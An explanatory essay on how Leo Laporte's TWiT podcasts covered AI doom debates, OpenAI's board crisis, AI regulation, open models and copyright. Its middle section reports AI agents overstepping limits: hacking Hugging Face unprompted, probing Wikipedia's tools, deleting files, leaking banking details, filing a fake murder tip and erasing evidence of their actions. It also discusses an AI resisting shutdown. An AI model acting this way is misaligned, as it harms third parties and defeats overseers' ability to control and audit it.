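The question came up again in September 2026, when Anthropic researchers warned publicly that AI could kill all humans. Laporte hosted a discussion of whether the warnings were "a real threat or a convenient narrative" for Silicon Valley's biggest players, according to the description of TWiT's *Adversarial Clothing* (2026). Three days later he appeared with Jarvis and Father Robert Ballecer on TWiT's *Large Linguine Model* (2026), which has the tagline "Inside the AI Doom Debate". TWiT's *Real Gs Move in Silence Like Lasagna* (2026), from October, covered whether people should worry about "catastrophic" risks reported in a leak, according to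 its description. Jarvis's suspicion had become a regular topic on Laporte's shows. The descriptions are unsigned and don't give Laporte's own answer.

### Kelly's case against the doomers

Laporte was much less guarded with Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, who appeared in November 2025. He called Kelly's view of AI the most sensible thing he had ever read on the subject. Martineau asked Kelly to explain his claim that doomers are among the biggest promoters of AI hype. Kelly said that doomers and enthusiasts share one story, in which each AI builds a smarter one, faster each time, until something like a god either kills everyone or makes everyone immortal.

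Kelly thinks this story depends on "thinkism", his name for the belief that intelligence is all anyone needs to solve a problem. He said that Einstein wouldn't survive in a cage with a tiger, despite being smarter, and that the people who get things done aren't usually the smartest. But people are weaker than tigers and still keep them in zoos, because people can plan and make tools together. Kelly is right that thinking alone doesn't cure a disease or build a factory, but an AI that can give instructions to people and machines isn't limited to thinking.

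Kelly also saw "no evidence at all" that anything like a takeoff was beginning. He said the computing power that goes into AI was growing exponentially but the results were not, and that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was fairly small. He worried that AI which writes code for making more AI would end up good only at that. His view was defensible in November 2025 but is much harder to defend now. A year later, AI was writing most of the leading laboratories' code, doing a growing share of their research, and solving famous problems in mathematics, so its abilities went well beyond making AI. There is now some evidence of a takeoff to debate, though it doesn't prove that a runaway one will follow.

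Aguirre's argument doesn't depend on a takeoff. A system that took twenty years to become more capable than people would still have the same reason as the coffee robot to stay switched on. A slow arrival would help a lot by giving people more time to learn how to control the system, but they would still have to learn how.

Kelly's optimism is a choice rather than a forecast. He said he decides to be more optimistic every year, in the face of despair, because people can't build a good future that they haven't imagined. Nearly every Hollywood film about AI ends in disaster, he said, so people have no good future to aim for. He needs the world to create only 1 or 2 percent more than it destroys each year, since that adds up over centuries. Laporte said he finds history reassuring because it shows that things could be worse. Then he said of Kelly's outlook, "I wish I could live it", and asked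 how Kelly maintains it, which suggests that Laporte isn't sure AI will turn out well.

### Eighty years without nuclear war

Kurzweil and Aguirre disagree about nearly everything in AI, but within a week of each other they both took comfort from the history of nuclear weapons. Kurzweil told Laporte that the threats from AI are "real and serious" but that AI isn't an alien invasion, because people are creating it. "That might be worse," Laporte replied. Kurzweil then said that after the bombing of two Japanese cities, 99 percent of people would have expected nuclear weapons to be used again many times, but in 80 years they haven't been. He concluded that people can avoid the dangers of AI too, if they are diligent and train it to reflect their ethical ideals.

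Aguirre recalled that John von Neumann, Einstein and Oppenheimer had expected the spread of nuclear weapons to end in catastrophe, but said "we're still around". He concluded that people who understand a danger can make wiser choices about it. Laporte drew the same conclusion at the end of the interview. He said that people didn't use the bomb, by which he must have meant after 1945, because they knew it would be the end of life, and that "that realization saved us".

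Eighty years without nuclear war is weaker evidence than all three of them made it sound. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year, the world would still have had about a 45 percent chance of avoiding one for that long, so we can't tell from that record whether people were wise or lucky.

The comparison also fits Aguirre's proposal badly. Governments built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and then held back from using them, while he wants companies to hold back from building. A bomb can deter attacks while sitting in a silo for decades. A company that has spent billions of dollars on an AI system needs customers to use it every day, so deciding to build it is nearly the same as deciding to use it. Nuclear weapons also have no goals of their own, so deterrence works through the fear of retaliation among the people who control them, whereas Aguirre is worried about AI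 systems that nobody controls.

### Dangers that don't need a superintelligence

Laporte talks more readily about harms that are already here or close. The toxin example and his question to Kurzweil about jailbreaking (talking a system out of its safeguards) were both about people misusing AI. In June 2025 the show covered chatbots as therapists with Daniel Oberhaus, who wrote *The Silicon Shrink*, a book about AI in psychiatry. A chatbot can give a distressed person bad advice without being especially intelligent or having any plan, so someone who thinks extinction is nonsense can still take that danger seriously.

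In July 2026 Laporte opened an episode of TWiT's *Intelligent Machines* with a report from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company said that an AI OpenAI had not yet announced had hacked it with no person directing the attack. Laporte said, "It's starting to get weird."

By October there were enough of these stories to fill much of a show. TWiT's *Previously on Swarm Chasers* (2026) is named after the people who rush to respond when agents go wrong. In its description, agents delete critical files, post someone's banking details in Slack, the office chat program, and are called "hilariously unpredictable". Four days later, the news list for TWiT's *Agents Gone Wild* (2026) included OpenAI agents that had tried to hack Wikipedia's tools and flooded the site with traffic, and an Anthropic model that had submitted a fake tip about an unsolved murder.

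These incidents are far from extinction, but they bear on Aguirre's argument. He had said in 2025 that nobody could predict what such systems would do and that they would sometimes use illegal means to reach their goals. The break-in at Hugging Face looks much like that, though it isn't evidence that the AI was trying to preserve itself. People also found out about it, which is the least that Kass's countermeasures require. For that reason, another story on the *Swarm Chasers* list, headlined "AI agents can now erase the evidence of what they've done", is more worrying.

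## Who should control AI: company boards, governments and owners of training data

AI agents that hack other companies raise the question of who can tell an AI company to stop. OpenAI had given that power to the board of a nonprofit, which owed its duty to humanity rather than shareholders. The board kept its authority after OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary and took billions from Microsoft, so it could formally overrule anyone in the company.

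### OpenAI's board fires Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the directors used that authority to dismiss Sam Altman. According to Columbia Journalism Review, they suggested that he had been "less than candid" with them but didn't say about what. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and then to the whole staff. Hundreds of employees threatened to resign, and Altman was back within a week. Most commentators blamed the directors. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* agreed that they had overreached and explained themselves terribly. Lawfare listed "illusions about using corporate governance to engage in AI governance" among the losers.

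Laporte missed both Sunday shows about Altman's firing. Devindra Hardawar hosted the first, TWiT's *Waiting For the Pope Smoke* (2023), two days after it happened, with a panel that included Martineau, according to TWiT's *OpenAI Board Ousts CEO Sam Altman* (2023). Iain Thomson hosted the second, excerpted in TWiT's *OpenAI Staff Forces Altman Comeback* (2023). But TWiT's *Altman's Whiplash Weekend* (2023) shows that Laporte discussed the affair with Jarvis, Martineau and Ant Pruitt on *This Week in Google* on November 22. The notes in TWiT's *Competitive Pantomime* (2023) mention a "deep dive" into OpenAI by Martineau but don't include Laporte's views.

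He gave his opinion on April 2, 2025, after an interview with Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who had written a biography of Altman. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 813 transcript* (2025), Hagey gave the reasons that the directors had kept to themselves. She said they had spent a year fighting Altman over board seats, because he rejected their candidates and proposed his friends. They believed he had told them that products had passed a safety review when they hadn't. They also discovered, after months of asking, that he personally owned a startup fund they had thought belonged to OpenAI. Finally, two senior executives, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and chief technology officer Mira Murati, came to them with evidence. Sutskever brought a list of dozens of complaints, mostly documented with screenshots from Murati's Slack account.

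Laporte suggested that the directors had also objected to OpenAI's move toward profit. Hagey didn't think that was quite right, since the for-profit subsidiary already existed. Laporte was puzzled that almost everyone at OpenAI had backed Altman, and Hagey explained that they were backing a share sale Altman was arranging. It valued the company at nearly $90 billion, up from about $30 billion not long before. Many employees stood to make millions of dollars and expected the sale to collapse without him. Laporte concluded that it was "a profit deal."

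After Hagey left, he said, "If I were on that board I would have been just as upset." Richard Campbell, a co-host of *Windows Weekly* who was sitting in for Martineau, replied that the board should have been more direct about why it fired Altman. Jarvis thought the directors were trapped, because holding out could have killed the company.

Campbell is right that the directors explained themselves badly, but a better explanation might not have saved them. Even if employees had known everything in Hagey's book, millions of dollars of their money would still have depended on Altman's return, and the board that fired him couldn't make anyone work for his replacement. Laporte sympathized with the directors' grievance but didn't say whether he thinks a board like that can control an AI company.

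Karen Hao gave him a reason to doubt it that September. Before the crisis, she had planned to describe OpenAI mostly from the outside in *Empire of AI*. Afterward, she listed everyone who had ever worked there and contacted as many as she could. Some had kept detailed notes because they thought they were witnessing history. She no longer believes that money corrupted a pure nonprofit. She told TWiT that the founders chose the nonprofit form partly out of ego, to signal that they were the good guys, and always wanted to be first. If so, the directors were protecting a mission that the company's leaders had never fully shared.

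Playing devil's advocate, Laporte said he could understand why OpenAI's leaders treated every other approach as a dead end, since they thought they had found the philosopher's stone, a method that kept working as they made it bigger. Hao answered that researchers had known the method's weaknesses from early on and that OpenAI had never decided which human problem it was trying to solve. Laporte asked whether China would really win if American companies slowed down. She said the gap between the two countries had shrunk while Washington followed Silicon Valley's advice to restrict China's access to technology and leave American companies alone. At the end he read out a passage in which she called for thoughtful regulation, smaller-scale AI and public resistance to the technology giants. He said her story was important for everyone to understand, but didn't say whether he agreed with her proposals.

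By May 2026, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's shift to a for-profit structure had reached a jury. Laporte took neither side. He said in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 869 transcript* (2026) that trials like this end badly for both companies because each has to hand over its private papers. He cited Brockman's diary, in which Brockman wondered how to get Musk out and make a billion dollars. Laporte said Brockman had invested nothing in OpenAI and now held a share worth $30 billion. In a few weeks, the trial had made more of OpenAI's inner workings public than the board did when it fired Altman.

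### Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, went through a similar reversal in November 2026. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of alleged extramarital affairs, including one with a suspected Chinese intelligence operative, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Nvidia's chair then said the board did not intend to bring him back. On November 22, President Trump publicly called for his return. The next day the directors voted unanimously to reinstate him, and Nvidia announced his return as president, chief executive and board member.

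Nvidia said the vote followed an assessment that involved senior government officials. Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang and didn't consider his return a security risk. The directors may therefore have learned something that changed their minds, and the timing alone doesn't prove that they gave in to the president. But unlike OpenAI's board, which had faced pressure from its employees and biggest investor, Nvidia's board faced pressure from the government that enforces the rules on selling its chips abroad. Trump told Nvidia to keep investigating its own compliance with those rules.

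Laporte, Jarvis and Father Robert Ballecer discussed it two days after the vote. TWiT's *We Hardly Missed You* (2026) advertises a "fierce debate" over corporate governance and unchecked executive power but doesn't give their positions. The show returned to Huang on December 2, after he testified on Capitol Hill, according to TWiT.

### The White House plan to vet AI models

Laporte gave his clearest opinion on government control on May 6, 2026, after The New York Times reported that the White House was considering vetting AI models before their release. The administration's stated worry was probably Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Laporte said the plan sounded like a good idea on the surface but was "clearly a bad idea". He suspected that David Sacks, an investor and former Trump adviser on AI who was reportedly still advising,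 wanted to pick the winners and losers.

As evidence, Laporte cited CISA, the federal agency that protects computer networks and other infrastructure. Its director said in 2020 that the presidential election had been fair, and Laporte believes that politics has gutted the agency since. His complaint that nobody was there to take over its work shows that he wants the government to provide this protection, though he doesn't trust this administration to do it.

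Jarvis disagreed with Laporte on this point. An honest and independent agency would satisfy Laporte's objection, but Jarvis called the plan illogical. He asked Laporte to imagine a smart administration that understood technology. Even then, he said, nobody could say what procedure or standards to use, because the examiners would have to anticipate every possible malign use.

Jarvis is right that no test can cover everything people might do with a general-purpose system, but examiners can test for particular abilities. Breaking into computers is one of the easier ones to measure. Such a test is worth running even though a model that passed might be dangerous in some other way and shouldn't be called safe.

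Laporte's theory about Sacks looks weaker after what happened next. Trump was due to sign an order that month but pulled out. Fortune (2026) reported that technology billionaires had talked him out of it, and they had little reason to do so if the plan was a way for industry insiders to choose winners. Pressure for control was coming from Trump's own supporters. Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had signed a letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release, and polls showed that most Republicans feared AI's effect on jobs.

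The order Trump signed on June 2 was milder than the earlier version. It cut the government's maximum review time for a model from 90 days to 30, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The review is also voluntary, as Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* explained, so officials can see a model early but can't block it. This removes most of the danger Laporte saw, but also most of the government's control.

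His opinion of this plan is a poor guide to what he thinks of other measures, which differ a great deal:

- California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm and be able to shut their models down.
- California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.
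- The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets stricter rules for the riskier ones.
- Trump's December 2025 order aims to stop states from making their own AI rules. At the signing, in remarks that PBS News Hour broadcast, Sacks said that 50 states were "running in 50 different directions" and that the country needed a single federal standard.

Laporte doesn't give a view on any of the four in the interviews described here. New rules from California's governor were also on the agenda for the April 1, 2026 episode of *Intelligent Machines*. Laporte's distrust of Sacks might incline him against the December order, but his dislike of politicians choosing between companies could make him wary of state rules too.

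### Wide access as a form of control

When Laporte talks about control in general, he usually favors spreading the technology widely. He told Ray Kurzweil in March 2025 that nobody should want Google, Microsoft, OpenAI or China to control AI. He was very happy that AI hadn't become proprietary, since the methods behind language models were well known and many companies were using them. Kurzweil agreed and added that "sensible regulation" across many companies would be good.

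Laporte asked Kurzweil whether safety was a job for government. "I don't really have an answer to that," Kurzweil told TWiT. He said it depended on what the governments did, and that it was useful to have large companies with reputations and ethical guidelines to protect. Laporte also asked whether OpenAI was a good steward, and Kurzweil, who works at Google, thought it was. Three weeks later Hagey described on the show how OpenAI's directors had lost trust in its chief executive.

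Kurzweil wants everybody to have AI, but he also advises people to use models from big companies, because small companies have less to lose. Laporte called that a good point. Kurzweil's two positions are hard to combine, because the more widely the technology spreads, the less a few companies' reputations can protect anyone. Publishing methods also gives little power to people without the computers to run them, so a company can describe how it trained a model and still be one of the few that can afford to do it.

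In April 2026, Laporte asked in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 864 transcript* (2026) what would happen if companies built incredibly capable agents and priced them so that only wealthy people, who could spend $10,000 a month, could use them. Martineau thought AI was already heading that way. She cited a poll in which most Americans expected AI to do them more harm than good in everyday life. People who earned over $200,000 a year were the only exception. Jarvis replied that people were using AI more than ever, and that the poll's respondents were repeating what they had heard in the media.

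Open-weight models, like those Laporte runs at home, are one answer to high prices. In September 2025 he asked Harper Reed about Jarvis's idea that the hope for AI might lie with small open models instead of the giants. Reed was uneasy because Western companies seemed to be choosing closed models while the rest of the world chose open ones. He didn't think Americans were ready for the open-source movement to shift to a power base with different ethics and priorities. By November 2026 the case for open, globally owned models was on the *Intelligent Machines* agenda.

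Open models protect people from a company that raises its prices or abuses its position, but they also weaken the other kinds of control. Once anyone can download a model, neither a board nor a government can take it back. Aguirre's proposal not to build superintelligence would also be harder to enforce if anyone with enough computers could start from a powerful open model.

### Whether AI has a right to read

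Companies that train language models copy enormous amounts of text, much of it under copyright. American law allows some copying without permission as fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. AI companies argue that training is transformative because a model learns from a work instead of republishing it. Publishers answer that AI companies copy whole works to build commercial products that compete with the publishers. The New York Times made that argument when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023.

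Jarvis testified before a Senate subcommittee the next month. Rich Skrenta, who runs the Common Crawl Foundation, later recalled him telling the subcommittee that copyright was never originally meant to apply to news. The first federal copyright law, passed in 1790, supports that claim because it covered only books, maps and charts. But Congress added newspapers long ago, so the original law can't settle a modern lawsuit.

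Common Crawl is a nonprofit that has copied a sample of the web roughly every month since 2007 and gives the results away. More than 10,000 research papers cite it. On *Intelligent Machines* on August 20, 2025, Skrenta claimed that Common Crawl supplies 90 to 100 percent of the training text in nearly every language model, although Jarvis pointed out that OpenAI had added other sources (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 833 transcript*, 2025). Common Crawl stays out of paywalled pages and obeys robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a website crawlers should leave alone. About a quarter of sites refused it by 2025, whereas none had ten years earlier.

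Before the interview, Laporte described three groups with different needs: AI companies that want all the information, publishers that need payment for it, and "we the users", who just want an answer. He said he had sympathy for all three. Although he counted himself among the users, he also owns a podcast network, TWiT, which puts its shows and transcripts on the open web. A chatbot that summarized an episode would leave out the advertisements that pay for it.

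Skrenta wants courts to expand fair use. "Robots are people too," he said, and a robot that walks into a library should be able to read the books. Laporte said he was 100 percent in Skrenta's court and had tried to make the same case himself. He considers refusing crawlers a violation of the open web. He explained that creators don't want big companies to take their work for free and make money from it, but added that he was speaking for them even if he didn't agree with them. He and Jarvis agree on the main question, since Jarvis also thinks training is fair use.

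Viewers were complaining in the YouTube chat that AIs aren't people. Martineau told Skrenta she thought they were bothered by the idea that for-profit companies have a "seemingly God given right" to scoop up everyone's copyrighted work. Skrenta replied that a publisher who leaves Common Crawl out of anger at a rich startup also shuts out thousands of poorer projects, such as a doctoral student's. He's right about the student, but he didn't explain why the startup shouldn't pay.

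Comparing a model to a human reader has the same weakness. A person who reads a library book can't then answer questions about it for millions of paying customers. A company decides what to train the model on, makes the copies and collects the fees, so the right Laporte defends would in practice belong to the company.

### What publishers would get

Laporte proposed that all AI companies use one shared crawl. That would help the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and has complained that AI crawlers are overwhelming its servers. Skrenta thought most AI companies were open to the idea, and Laporte said it sounded like the solution. A shared crawl would reduce the number of crawlers, but it wouldn't get anyone paid for their articles.

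On money, Skrenta pointed to traffic. He said the hotel company Marriott spends a billion dollars a year to appear in Google's results and now wants chatbots to recommend its rooms as well. Jarvis had just met a newspaper executive who worried about how readers would find the paper through AI but also said the paper was blocking all of it. A hotel makes its money when someone books a room, but a publisher like Consumer Reports, Martineau's employer, sells the answer itself. Laporte had explained, well before Skrenta arrived, that people have less reason to subscribe if a chatbot tells them which car to buy.

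Skrenta also said that losing one site's 10,000 pages doesn't matter, because he can always find another five billion, but that losing The New York Times hurts research. Both claims can be true, since a historian needs that particular newspaper and a language model may not. They help explain why a single publisher has so little bargaining power against an AI company.

Two federal judges in San Francisco had ruled on the question in June 2025, though neither decision binds other courts. William Alsup decided that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but could not keep a library of pirated ones. Jarvis noted that the authors got nothing from those purchases because Anthropic had bought used copies. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it hadn't shown that the training harmed their sales, but he thought that training without permission would often be illegal.

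Judge Chhabria thought that famous novelists have little to fear from AI and obscure writers have more. Laporte thought it was quite the opposite. The transcript quotes him as saying "the fears of the world", but he almost certainly said "the Dears", after Brian Dear, a writer Skrenta had just mentioned. Dear was angry that a chatbot had read his history of an early computer system, and Skrenta thought he should have been happy to have a reader. An obscure author may well gain from the attention, but it wouldn't stop AI-written books from crowding such authors out of the market, which was Chhabria's concern.

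After Skrenta left, Laporte admitted that he had been arguing about this with Steve Gibson. Cloudflare, a company that many websites use to handle their traffic, had started blocking AI crawlers. Laporte instinctively felt that this was wrong, but when he tried to explain why, he could only repeat "open web." When Jarvis asked Martineau whether she felt in better hands after hearing Skrenta, she said she never felt good about anything.

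She does use AI for research, and in April 2026 she said Google's NotebookLM was phenomenal for finding the right study among the 50 or so she had collected for an article. But like Blodget, she does her thinking as she writes, so she objects to having AI produce the first draft. She also worries that employers who want more articles for less money will push journalists into it. Laporte agreed with her about the writing.

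AI companies also object when others learn from their work. During the trial in May 2026, Musk admitted that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, which means training its own system on their answers. Anthropic had complained that a Chinese developer opened 24,000 accounts to do the same to Claude. Jarvis said it was ironic for these companies to object after taking other people's intellectual property, and Laporte agreed. Anthropic can argue that its customers accept terms of service, while an author has no chance to set terms for someone who buys a used book. But anyone who thinks an AI has a right to read will find it hard to explain why that right shouldn't include Claude's answers.
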